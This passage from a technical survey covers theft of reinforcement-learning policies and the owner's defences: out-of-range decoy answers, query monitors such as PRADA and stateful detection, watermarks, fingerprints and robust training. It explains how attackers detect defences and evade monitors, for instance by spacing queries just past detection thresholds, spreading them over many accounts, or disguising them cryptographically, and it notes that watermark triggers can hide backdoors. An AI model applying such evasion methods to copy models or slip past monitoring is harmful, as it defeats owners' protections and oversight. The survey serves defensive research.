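The attacker in those tests didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could send every state twice and infer from mismatched answers that the state is out of range, just as they could from a refusal. This would work because the victims in these experiments always give the same action in the same state, while two random draws of several motor commands practically never match.

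In the worked example, about one state in twelve is in range, so the attacker would expect to find an in-range state after about 23 queries. Locating Hopper's 22 limits by binary search would take around 440 queries instead of 220. The attacker could then run the original attack inside those limits and receive true answers. These searches would add very little to the 5 million queries that copying Hopper already takes.

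An attacker whose guesses are less accurate needs more queries to find the first state in range. If each of 17 inputs has a 50% chance of being in range, the search would take about 260,000 queries, which is still feasible. At 30%, it would take more than a billion. The defence might hold in that case, unless the attacker found a better starting point, for instance by setting most inputs close to zero, a value that joint angles and speeds often pass through.

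Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that an attacker might spot the randomness from the variance of the answers. They suggest, but did not test, answering an out-of-range query as if it were a random or fixed state inside the range. A random state would still produce different answers to the same query, and a fixed state would produce the same answer to very different queries, which is just as easy to notice.

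Nobody appears to have published an attack adapted to this defence. Zhuang's doctoral dissertation, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (2025), repeats the original results without adding one. The nearest test is in *ADAGE* (2025), which concerns graph neural networks, models that make predictions about items in a network of connections. The owner adds noise to the answers, and an attacker repeats each query and averages the replies. Repeating each query up to 200 times didn't defeat the defence, but 1,000 repeats improved the copy. That attacker had to recover the true answer from noisy replies, whereas an attacker facing random answers outside the working range only has to notice the noise, for which two queries are enough.

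If the policy normally samples its actions, as many PPO policies do, its answers also vary inside the working range. The attacker would then need to repeat a query enough times to distinguish the policy's usual action distribution from a uniform one.

### A decoy that gives consistent wrong answers

An owner could compute the wrong action from the state with a secret formula, so that the same state always gets the same answer. But if the formula gave unrelated actions for two almost identical states, its answers would differ from those of a normal controller, whose actions usually change smoothly with the state. A second neural network trained to give wrong answers would produce actions that are repeatable and also change smoothly.

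*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes such a decoy for image classifiers. The defence treats an image as suspicious if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. As that probability falls, the output shifts gradually from the classifier's answer to that of a network trained to avoid the right class, so there is no sharp boundary for an attacker to find. The defence reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for ordinary users fell by less than 0.5%.

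Theoretical work also supports making errors depend on the query. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) found that an attacker can easily reconstruct a model if the owner only adds independent noise to its answers, and that effective defences tailor the error to the query and the expected attack.

A decoy for a controller would also have to be at least as hard to imitate as the policy it protects. Stealthy Imitation moves towards states where the victim is hard to imitate, so a decoy that was easier to imitate than the real policy would guide the search to the realistic states. Nobody appears to have built such a decoy for a reinforcement-learning policy.

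### Attackers who don't have to guess

Giving random answers to queries outside the working range does nothing against an attacker who already has realistic states. An operator gets these states by running the machine, and a watcher gets them from the recordings. The defence also doesn't affect outsiders such as Fan and colleagues' attacker, who send no queries.

Even a rough description of the inputs can be enough to copy a policy. Zhuang and colleagues trained successful copies on states drawn using only the true mean and standard deviation of each input. In a related test with a million queries, errors in the standard deviations did less harm than errors in the means. A manual that lists normal operating values could therefore replace the search for the working range, as could a public simulator. Every robot in these experiments has a public simulator, so the defence makes most sense for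 a private machine with undocumented sensors.

For a policy that acts on camera images, limits on each input are useless because every possible image, including pure noise, has pixel values between 0 and 255. The owner would need a detector that checks the whole image. Kariyappa and Qureshi's detector wouldn't work because it relies on class probabilities, which a network that outputs motor commands doesn't produce.

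The same weakness exists to a lesser degree with ordinary sensors, because the defence checks each input separately. A walking robot may swing each leg fully forward in turn but never both together. A query with both legs forward would pass the check and get the policy's true answer. Inputs are strongly correlated in real states from the three simulated robots, so the range probably contains many such impossible combinations. A check on combinations would reject more of the attacker's queries, but also more genuine states that did not occur in training.

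### When a real sensor leaves the range

Zhuang and colleagues argue that the defence has no downside for the owner, because valid queries still get correct answers. They don't report the victim's return with the defence switched on, and their argument holds only if real readings never leave the training range. Sensors drift as they age or heat up, and a robot may receive a harder push than any in its simulator. An undefended policy might still act sensibly on a reading just beyond the limit, but a defended one acts at random if even one sensor is out of range, and continues to do so for as long as the fault lasts.

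An attacker who can tamper with the observations could make the policy act randomly by pushing one reading past its limit, without needing a surrogate model or gradients. Random actions may do less damage than carefully chosen ones, but they can still make a walking robot fall.

If the owner can tell the machine's own sensor readings from outside queries, the policy can skip the check for those readings. A policy that controls customers' machines remotely can't easily separate them, because a thief's query looks like any other customer's. Widening the limits would allow for some drift but would also give the attacker more true answers. Stopping the machine or holding its position would be safer than a random action, but a fixed response reveals the limits, as a refusal does. A fixed response is still the better choice for a machine that could injure someone, since an attacker can probably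 find the limits anyway by repeating a query.

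## Monitoring queries for signs of copying

When a policy answers queries over the internet, its owner can log every state each customer submits and look for signs of copying. For example, an attacker might send each state twice to find out whether the answers are random, but a machine with noisy sensors would almost never send two identical queries. The attacker can hide the pairs by changing the last digit of one input, because an ordinary policy gives nearly the same action in nearly the same state.

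*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query monitoring among the defences available to companies that offer models online. Researchers designed the monitors described here for classifiers and tested none of them on a reinforcement-learning policy. A machine controlled by a policy sends very different queries from a customer sorting photographs, so the results may not apply to policies.

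### What a monitor can measure

The simplest measure is the number of queries. Another is coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible inputs a customer has explored. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier monitor for decision trees that raises an alarm when coverage passes a limit. They object that an honest customer may also explore widely, as a robot would when its owner moves it to a new site.

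A monitor can also check how close queries are to the boundaries between classes, where a copier learns the most. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, built such a monitor for decision trees and tested it against attackers who hid each useful query among 40 harmless ones. They judged the defence effective overall, but attackers did better when they had more real data. A policy's boundaries are the points where it switches between actions. A cart balancing a pole crosses them constantly, so legitimate queries would cluster there too.

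The remaining measures are how similar a customer's queries are to one another and how far they depart from normal operation. Most research on classifiers has focused on similarity.

### PRADA and the spacing of queries

PRADA looks for unnatural spacing between queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected honest queries to do the same. Many copiers start with a few real images and make thousands more by shifting them in steps of a fixed size, which produces spikes in the distances. For each customer, the monitor works as follows:

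1. When a query arrives, it measures the distance to the nearest stored query that the model put in the same class.
2. It adds this distance to a list. It stores the query itself only if the distance is large enough, which saves memory.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. It calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 when the remaining distances follow a bell curve. If W falls below a threshold δ, it raises an alarm.

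The table shows how many queries four attacks on a road-sign classifier made before PRADA detected them. Juuti and colleagues divided benign queries into blocks of 50 and counted each block with at least one alert as a false alarm.

| Threshold δ | False alarms | Small steps from real images | Large steps from real images | Random colour changes | Random images, then points between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
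| 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | Missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | Missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

PRADA mostly detects an attacker's switch from one kind of query to another, and the copy may already be good by then. On handwritten digits, it detected the large-step attack after 130 to 140 queries. A copy trained on the attacker's first 100 real images already scored 83% for agreement with the victim, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. Stopping the attacker early does more to prevent transfer attacks than to prevent copying. Perturbations made with the early copy caused the victim to give the attacker's chosen wrong label 6.5% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the later copy.

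An adaptive attacker can send dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. The true number may be higher, because they calculated the distances needed but did not produce images with those distances, and several simple ways of making such images failed. A copier who uses only real images may not need dummies. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the victim with photographs from other collections.

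### Stateful detection and what defeated it

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to catch attackers who develop an adversarial perturbation by querying the victim directly. (This Chen is not the one who led the extraction study.) Such attackers change an image slightly, check the victim's answer and change the image again, so their queries are very similar.

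The monitor keeps each account's recent queries. A neural network first reduces every image to 256 numbers, and it is trained to place shifted, rotated or brightened versions of an image close together. For each new query, the monitor averages the distances to the 50 nearest stored ones. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor clears the history and the owner closes the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training images would trigger it if someone submitted them all in random order.

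An attacker making an adversarial image would lose one account each time the monitor detected the attack. Two standard attacks triggered 6,377 and 288 detections per image. Both figures equal the number of queries divided by about 51, so the monitor caught these attackers almost as soon as it had 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker who disguised each query with a specially trained network succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 detections. Another attacker, who trained a small surrogate around a single image, succeeded 14% of the time, with 82 detections.

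Later attackers did much better by learning from the monitor's reactions. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) use early rejections or bans to work out how similar two queries can be without being flagged, then keep later queries just far enough apart. This raised the success rate of the best attacks from near zero to almost 100% against four monitors, including the one from 2019. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the same strategy beats its newer monitor only by adding so much noise that the attack is no longer useful.

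A monitor reveals less to an attacker if it delays its response. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest closing an account only after a random number of further queries, or when its query count reaches the next power of two. The delay also gives the attacker more answers, which matters more when the attacker is using them to copy the model than when the goal is a single adversarial image.

Stateful detection can't catch a transfer attack prepared entirely on a surrogate. Its designers acknowledge this limitation and leave the detection of copying to future work.

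### Honest machines send similar queries

Photographs sent to a classifier often have little in common. A robot that chooses an action 100 times a second submits states that barely change from one query to the next, and a robot standing still may submit almost the same state for minutes. Both monitors could mistake these similar queries for an attack.

One of PRADA's tests resembles a control task. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car approaching road signs, using 207 sequences of 30 pictures. The distances between pictures were small within each sequence and large between sequences, so they didn't fit a bell curve. At a threshold of 0.94, the only one in the paper's table that caught all four attacks, these benign sequences caused many false alarms.

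Stateful detection could be worse. If a robot's successive states are as close together, relative to the threshold, as the queries in the two standard attacks, the monitor would flag a legitimate robot every 51 queries. At 100 queries a second, the first flag would come after about half a second, and the owner would close the robot's account.

The owner could set the threshold using real sequences of states, but it would then have to be very low. An attacker could stay above it by keeping queries further apart than a robot's successive states. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this conflict between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures.

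The Stealthy Imitation attack draws its states at random, so it avoids closely spaced queries. PRADA might even accept these queries while flagging those from a real robot. In Juuti and colleagues' tests of PRADA, images made of random pixels produced distances between queries that were close to a bell curve, and they caused no false alarms at high thresholds.

Unlike unrelated photographs, each state in a sequence should follow from the previous state and the action the policy returned, so an owner with a simulator can also check each query against a prediction. States drawn at random would almost always fail this check, and a querier has no simulator to generate a believable sequence. Someone with recordings might manage it, since Fan and colleagues trained a network on only 20 episodes to predict the next observation. The owner would have to allow for restarts, lost messages and several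 machines sharing an account. This check seems a better starting point for a policy than either similarity measure, but it needs testing on real customers' data and against attackers who know about it.

### Copiers who send ordinary states

Even a perfect test for normal operation would not detect an attacker who is the machine's operator, because the queries come from a real machine doing its usual job. Chen and colleagues argue in their 2020 extraction study that analysing query patterns can hardly stop such an attacker. Yet they list monitoring as a possible defence because imitation learning may have recognisable query patterns. They do not test the idea.

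Each view may be right about a different kind of attacker. Chen and colleagues' attacker records ordinary episodes, which contain nothing unusual. But an attacker who queries the victim policy wherever the copy strays would submit states that the victim rarely reaches by itself. A monitor might detect that a customer's machine keeps reaching bad states that the policy should have avoided, although a worn or badly adjusted machine would look similar.

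The recordings can also be too short to attract attention. Behzadan and Hsu's smallest CartPole recording covered two episodes, no more than a customer might use to try out the product. The owner receives no queries if the policy runs on the buyer's own hardware, or if the copier only watches someone else's machine.

*MISLEADER* (2025) is designed to defend a model without assuming that a thief's queries differ from ordinary ones. That assumption may fail for the most capable thieves. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues (2024) found that access to realistic data affects the success of extraction more than the method of choosing queries, and thieves with the most realistic data also send the most normal-looking queries.

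### Rate limits and split accounts

Limiting the number of queries can't stop copying if legitimate users need as many as an attacker. The Stealthy Imitation attack used 5 million queries to copy Hopper, and a robot choosing 100 actions a second would make that many in less than a day. Charging for queries has the same weakness. At $1.50 per thousand, the price that Chen, Carlini and Wagner quote for Google's image service in 2019, the attack would cost $7,500, while a legitimate customer running that robot would pay almost $13,000 a day.

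A rate limit works much better for a policy that acts rarely. Suppose a policy sets the heating in office buildings once an hour. If the owner allows each customer 24 queries a day, a thief who needs 5 million would take about 570 years with one account. The limit protects only against thieves who need many queries, and a thief with a good set of recordings could need far fewer.

An attacker can also evade detection by opening more accounts, because PRADA and the 2019 version of stateful detection check each account's queries separately. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough accounts can get round PRADA. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assume that each account costs something, such as a new phone number or credit card. Feng and colleagues consider accounts so cheap that per-account detection fails trivially.

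Blacklight, one of the monitors that Feng and colleagues attacked, compares each query with those from all accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries across several accounts. This would work badly for a policy, because identical robots doing the same job send similar states all day, and many queries from honest customers would match each other. The owner could instead look for links between accounts in payment details or network addresses, which don't depend on the states.

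*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, with harder puzzles for customers whose queries reveal more about the model. Even a short puzzle could make a fast controller's action too late to be useful, but the delay would matter little for a policy that decides once an hour.

### Why most alarms would be false

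A monitor can have a low error rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because copiers are rare. Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 customers are copying its policy, and a monitor flags 95% of copiers and 1% of honest customers. On average it flags 4.75 copiers and about 100 honest customers, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are right. The table shows how the share of correct alarms depends on the percentage of honest customers flagged.

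| Honest customers wrongly flagged | Number of honest customers flagged | Number of copiers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.75 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.75 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4.75 | 83% |

Even the first row could be useful. A flagged customer is about 90 times as likely to be a copier as a customer chosen at random, and a company could check all 105 flagged customers by hand, for instance by asking whether each one owns a machine that needs the policy. Closing all 105 accounts would be much worse, because the policy might be controlling customers' machines at the time.

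These rates apply to a single check of each customer, but false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks repeatedly. If it checks every customer daily, and each check independently has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest customer, it will flag about 97% of honest customers at least once in a year.

Published false-alarm rates are also hard to compare with the table, because they are per query or per block of queries instead of per customer. PRADA's rate of 0.1% applies to blocks of 50 queries. A robot sending 100 queries a second completes 172,800 blocks a day, so at that rate it would trigger about 173 false alarms a day. An owner needs to measure false alarms per customer per month, using logs from customers known to be honest.

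### Limits on any monitor of queries

Better statistics can't completely solve the problem, at least for some models. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed how to learn from queries that an observer can't interpret. The learner disguises each query with a secret mask, so the set looks random, and uses the secret to extract useful information from the answers. An observer with realistic computing power learns no more from the exchange than from a set of random examples.

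The disguise relies on a problem called learning parity with noise, in which the solver has to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver sees many random strings and is told, for each one, whether the bits at those positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some of these answers are wrong. The proofs assume that no efficient method can find the positions.

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) applied the idea to efficient monitors that analyse the distribution of a customer's queries and let honest customers use the model freely. If a reasonably small decision tree could represent the model, no such monitor can guarantee to stop copying, assuming a strong version of the puzzle's difficulty.

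The proof doesn't show that a thief could hide while querying a robot's policy. Canetti and Karchmer's method for decision trees disguises its queries as uniformly random inputs. Karchmer extended the technique to other distributions in which the input variables are independent, but only for simpler models. A working machine's states are not uniformly random, and their variables are not independent, so such disguised queries would stand out.

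Karchmer also describes how a monitor could provide provable security. Roughly, the monitor would have to make every customer's queries resemble honest ones, and the model would have to be hard to learn from honest queries. Policies often fail the second condition, because behaviour cloning and GAIL can copy them from recordings of ordinary operation. Even if a monitor forced attackers to send queries that resemble honest ones, they could still copy such a policy.

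### Copying campaigns against language models

Companies that offer language models have experienced large-scale copying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said it had identified campaigns by three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to train their own models on the outputs of its model, Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

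That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. A limit on each account's volume would probably have missed many of these accounts. The figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, so they don't give a detection rate. Language models receive written requests instead of sequences of sensor readings, so whatever patterns exposed these accounts might not appear in queries to a controller.

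The number of accounts is more relevant to policies, because it shows how many a well-funded copier might assemble. If the 5 million queries used to copy Hopper were spread over 24,000 accounts, each account would make about 208. Copying the hourly heating policy, which would take 570 years with one account, could take nine days with 24,000.

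## Proving that a policy was copied: watermarks and fingerprints

An owner who suspects that a rival's product contains a copy of their policy needs evidence of the copying. A watermark is unusual behaviour that the owner trains into the policy before release and later looks for in the suspected copy. A fingerprint is a test derived from the policy without changing it, usually from mistakes that an independently trained policy would be unlikely to share.

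Watermarks and fingerprints don't prevent copying, but they may deter a thief who plans to sell the copy, because the owner could prove the theft. They do little to deter someone who wants a surrogate for preparing transfer attacks, because the owner will probably never get to examine the surrogate.

### Marks made of impossible states

*Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) presents a watermark designed to expose the theft of a policy's weights. The owner trains the policy in two environments, the real task and a small artificial one whose states can't occur in the task. In each artificial state, one action earns a reward and leads to the next state in a loop. Any other action earns a penalty and ends the episode.

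Their CartPole version has four such states, with the cart 5 units from the centre and the pole tilted by 25 degrees, just beyond the simulator's limits of 4.8 units and 24 degrees. The policy has to alternate between pushing right and left. They trained a DQN with one episode in the artificial environment after every ten ordinary ones. To check a suspect policy, the owner runs it in the artificial environment and measures its return. The marked DQN averaged the maximum return of 500 in both environments. Unmarked DQN, A2C and PPO policies also scored 500 in ordinary CartPole, but only 1.4 to 2.8 in the artificial environment.

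Four states with two actions each are too few for strong proof. If an unrelated deterministic policy is equally likely to choose either action in each state, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right and then repeating the loop for a perfect score. Twenty states would reduce the chance to about one in a million, although Behzadan and Hsu warn that more complex sequences take more training. Policies that sample their actions are harder to identify, because even a marked policy that chooses the right action 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without an error.

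Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, object to watermarks made of unusual states because, in a control task, a trigger that appeared by accident, perhaps through a faulty sensor, could make a robot crash. Behzadan and Hsu themselves note that the same technique could hide a malicious backdoor in a self-driving policy.

A thief can also recognise impossible states and give false answers during the ownership test. If the thief added the range check that Zhuang and colleagues proposed for owners, the stolen policy would respond to every trigger state with a random action.

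### Why imitation leaves the mark behind

In their 2020 extraction study, Chen and colleagues tested whether this kind of watermark survives imitation. They trained three marked CartPole policies with each of A2C, PPO and DQN, then copied them with their usual method. The copies earned the same return as the marked policies in normal play, but they behaved quite differently in the artificial environment and didn't reproduce the mark.

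When a watermark consists of a policy's actions in impossible states, a thief who steals the weights also gets the watermark, because the same weights produce both the useful and the marked behaviour. Someone who copies the policy by recording its actions sees only ordinary states, so the copy's actions in the impossible states depend on how its own network generalises.

A watermark can survive imitation only if it affects behaviour that the copier sees. This conflicts with the usual aim of keeping the mark out of normal operation, where it might reduce performance or attract attention.

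### Marks in ordinary states

Chen and colleagues' 2021 method puts the mark in ordinary states where a different action does no harm. The owner embeds it in three steps:

1. Run the unmarked policy from a random state. At each step, try every action other than the preferred one and check that the episode still ends with a good score. Also check that the policy has no strong preference. If a state fails, start again elsewhere, until enough consecutive states pass.
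2. Retrain the policy with an extra reward for choosing a less preferred action in those states.
3. Run the retrained policy from the same starting points and record its action probabilities as the watermark.

In CartPole, the extra reward was 10, compared with the usual 1 per step. Reversing every push would have toppled the pole, so the researchers changed only every second action in a sequence of six.

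To check a suspect, the owner places it in the first marked state, collects 10,000 actions to estimate its probabilities, and repeats this through the sequence. The distance in each state is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

d = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the marked policy's probability of action a, and q(a) is the suspect's. The owner adds up the distances in each sequence, averages the totals, and identifies the suspect as a copy if the result is at most 0.5.

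That threshold can be loose for a randomised policy. If the marked policy pushes left 70% of the time in all six states and an unrelated policy does so 50% of the time, the total distance is 0.49, which is too small to rule out the unrelated policy as a copy. For a deterministic policy, a single different action makes the distance infinite.

The tests used 20 marked policies for each task, with 120 unmarked policies for CartPole and 80 for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

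| Result | CartPole, marked during training | CartPole, marked afterwards | LunarLander, marked during training | LunarLander, marked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked policies identified | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Identified after further training | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Identified after rounding weights to 16 bits | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Unmarked policies wrongly identified | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

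The further training lasted only 50 episodes for CartPole and 100 for LunarLander. Chen and colleagues didn't test copies made by imitation. They argued that distillation, which trains a new network on the outputs of the old one, needs too much data and computing power to be practical for removing the mark. But marked CartPole policies had already been copied by imitation in Chen's 2020 study.

A close copy might carry this mark, because the marked states can occur in normal play. But the search starts from random states, so the marked sequences may be rare in a copier's recordings. DQfD could also erase the mark, since the environment's rewards don't favour keeping an arbitrary choice.

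*Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) uses a similar idea against cloning of systems that route tasks among software agents. The watermark is in how the system chooses between options that do the same job, so anyone who copies those choices would also copy the watermark.

### Fingerprints from shared mistakes

Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, derive a fingerprint from a policy's weaknesses. The owner computes a mask, a small perturbation that can be added to any state and changes each input by at most 0.05. The mask should fool the owner's policy and modified versions of it, but not independently trained policies. The owner trains five comparison policies with the same algorithm and network structure, and looks for a mask r that maximises:

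L( π_V(s + r), a_V ) − L( π_i(s + r), a_i )

The first term measures how strongly the mask pushes the owner's policy, π_V, away from its normal action, a_V. The second measures the same effect on comparison policy π_i, and applies only in states where both policies normally choose the same action. The owner averages this second term over the five comparison policies.

To check a suspect policy, the owner runs it for ten episodes and applies a different mask to its states for 40 steps in each. The owner's policy receives the same altered states. If the two policies choose the same action at least half the time, that mask counts as a vote for theft. The owner concludes that the policy was stolen if more than half of the masks count as votes for theft.

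The tests covered Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, with one DQN, one A2C and one PPO victim policy for each game. Exact copies agreed with the victim policy almost 100% of the time. FLARE flagged all six copies and none of the 30 independent policies.

The lack of false accusations is less reassuring because the tests didn't include a new policy trained with the victim's algorithm, which an honest competitor might well have. The only independent policies that shared the victim's algorithm were the ones used to design the masks. The printed formula for screening masks is also lenient, because it uses the comparison policy that disagrees most with the victim instead of the one that disagrees least.

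In Pong, FLARE still identified copies after many kinds of modification. Copies received nine or ten votes out of ten after 200 episodes of further training, and between seven and ten after the researchers removed a quarter of the network's connections and retrained it. In Ms. Pac-Man, modified A2C copies received six to nine votes, but nearly all the modified DQN and PPO copies went undetected.

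Those DQN and PPO copies had also lost between 40% and 87% of their return, counting the return from the worst possible actions as zero. Tekgul and Asokan consider a copy useless if it loses 40% or more. But further training that does so much damage is a weak attack, and a thief who tuned it better might keep the return and still escape detection.

Adversarial training removed the fingerprint from a stolen Pong DQN without reducing its return, and the stolen policy then received no votes identifying it as a copy. An owner can respond by adversarially training the policy before making the fingerprints. Copies of a Pong policy prepared this way still received eight or nine votes after the thief adversarially trained them again.

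Making the mask as small as possible weakens the test. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes the general difficulty of choosing a distance from the decision boundary that makes a fingerprint both robust to modification and unique to one model. Tekgul and Asokan compared a Pong DQN with a version of it trained for 200 more episodes. In states where the two policies normally acted alike and the mask fooled the original, they agreed in only 12% of cases under minimum-size masks, against 92% under FLARE's larger ones.

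FLARE has no results for copies made by imitation. Tekgul and Asokan tried Chen and colleagues' extraction method but couldn't produce good copies, and left the question to future work. Perturbations often transfer between a policy and its copy, which suggests that some fingerprints might still work. But FLARE chooses masks that fail on separately trained networks, and an imitator trains a separate network, so the masks might fail on the copy too.

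### Marks for robot models

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GuardVLA. The owner hides a six-bit message in the training images as a faint pattern and fine-tunes the model on them. To check a suspect model, the owner replaces the part that passes image features to the language model and the part that outputs actions. The modified model then outputs the probability that it carries the mark, so the robot doesn't have to do anything unusual.

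On simulated tasks with three kinds of model, this probability averaged at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones. Marking changed the task success rate by between −2.8 and +3.6 percentage points. The mark also survived fine-tuning on different tasks, rounding the weights to 4 bits, and an attempt to suppress the detector's response. Rounding and suppression reduced task success from 96.8% to about 86%.

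GuardVLA's percentages are the detector's confidence about individual models. They don't measure how often it would wrongly flag an honest developer's model, which would require tests on many independent models. A simpler version, which replaced only the output part, gave 98% confidence that an official unmarked model carried the mark.

Sun and colleagues also report that the watermark survived distillation, but the student network started as an exact copy of the watermarked one and trained for only 400 steps. Someone copying the policy from recordings would start without those weights, so the test doesn't show that the watermark survives imitation.

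Ordinary fingerprints worked poorly on these models because different models performed the tasks in almost the same way. In one comparison, a fine-tuned copy scored 0.9989 for similarity and an unmarked model scored 0.9979. FLARE might face the same problem, and FLARE's tests covered only games with a fixed list of actions.

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), a watermark that an owner could detect using only video of the suspect robot. Many robot policies calculate an average action and add random noise to it. CoNoCo generates that noise from a secret seed and concentrates it in a secret band of frequencies, without changing the probability of each action at any single step. The owner later regenerates the noise and looks for a matching pattern in the robot's movements.

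The check uses coherency, which measures how strongly two signals are related at each frequency. Linear mechanics that don't change over time don't reduce coherency, so the owner can detect a mark in motor commands from the movements they cause. On a real wheeled robot, the check reliably detected the mark from 50 seconds of motion-capture data. In simulation, ordinary video was nearly always enough.

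Because this mark isn't stored in the policy's weights, a thief who takes only the weights and adds ordinary noise would lose it. CoNoCo therefore mainly detects reuse of the owner's whole control program. Amir and colleagues concede that distillation might remove the mark, but they didn't test this. A behaviour clone that sees only the current state can learn the average action and the amount of noise, but not the secret sequence.

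### Choosing a method and avoiding false accusations

The choice depends on what the owner expects a thief to take and how much access the owner will have to the suspect policy.

| Method | Access needed for the check | Stolen weights | Copy made by imitation | Evidence on false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential triggers | Submit impossible states | Identifies an unmodified copy | Mark lost | None among 3 unmarked policies |
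| Temporal watermarks | Put the policy in chosen states repeatedly | Identifies 83–98% after modification | Not tested | 1.6–5.8% |
| FLARE | Alter observations while the agent runs | Usually works, but adversarial training can defeat it | Not tested | None among 30 policies, some used to design the masks |
| GuardVLA | Replace internal parts | Survived every modification tested | Not tested | Too few models for a rate |
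| CoNoCo | Film or measure movement | Works only if the thief keeps the marked noise | Not tested, probably lost | Tested mainly against unmarked versions of the same policies |

GuardVLA has strong results for stolen weights, but it needs access to the model's internal parts, which a court or a cooperative supplier may be able to provide. FLARE needs less access, but it works by making the suspect policy act wrongly, so an owner should use it in a simulator and not on a working vehicle.

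When a policy has been copied by imitation, the best evidence may be how closely the copy's ordinary actions match the original's. An owner could repeat Chen and colleagues' fidelity comparison, checking whether the suspect acts more like the owner's policy than several independently trained policies do. This would work only for tasks that competent policies perform differently, and the robot models in Sun and colleagues' comparison were too alike for it. Records of suspicious queries could support the case.

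As with query monitoring, a low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose an owner checks 50 rival policies, two of them stolen, for a temporal watermark added during training, and the test has the same error rates as on CartPole. On average, the owner would identify 1.9 stolen policies and wrongly accuse 2.0 honest developers. Requiring two marks to match would reduce false accusations to less than 0.1 if the errors were independent. The owner also needs spare marks, because a check can reveal the triggers to the thief.

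A dishonest owner could also claim someone else's policy. Tekgul and Asokan tested an accuser who made masks without trying to exclude independent policies. Against the Pong PPO policy, these masks received five of ten votes at the normal size and seven or eight at larger sizes. A judge should therefore limit the mask size and test the masks on other independent policies. Registering the policy and its fingerprints with a trusted third party before release would help settle competing claims.

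*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) uses decoy keys to put scores from different tasks on a common scale. Decoys can also help an owner estimate the risk of a false accusation without training hundreds of independent policies. The owner scores the suspect policy's actions with the real secret key and, for example, 999 decoys generated in the same way. If the suspect has no connection to the mark, the real key should score highest in only about one in a thousand tests.

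## Training policies to withstand transferred perturbations

Defences against copying don't stop an outsider from training a separate policy for the same task and computing perturbations on it to attack the deployed one. But the owner can train the deployed policy so that small perturbations do little harm, whoever computes them. This differs from checking observations for attacks while the agent runs, and from training against hostile opponents in the environment.

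Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε, and let W be the lowest expected return the victim can get over an episode under any such attack. Perturbations computed on a surrogate are subject to the same ε, so they can't push the expected return below W, however closely the surrogate matches the victim. The same limit applies to attacks that need no surrogate, such as Xiao and colleagues' finite-difference attack, which estimates the victim's gradient by raising and lowering each number in the input in turn. For an Atari state of 28,224 numbers, that takes 56,448 queries per gradient.

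A guaranteed lower bound on W requires a proof that no permitted perturbation can take the return below it. Running attacks can't establish such a bound, because a better attack might always push the return lower. Most published results for robust policies come from attacks rather than proofs.

### When a perturbation can't change the action

Suppose the best action's Q-value exceeds the second best's by 0.5, and each Q-value changes by at most 20 per unit of perturbation. Perturbation size here is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness level. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best action's Q-value and raise the second best's by at most 20ε each, so the gap shrinks by at most 40ε.

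| Size of perturbation | Most the gap can shrink | Action guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 3/255 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 5/255 | 0.78 | No |
| 8/255 | 1.25 | No |

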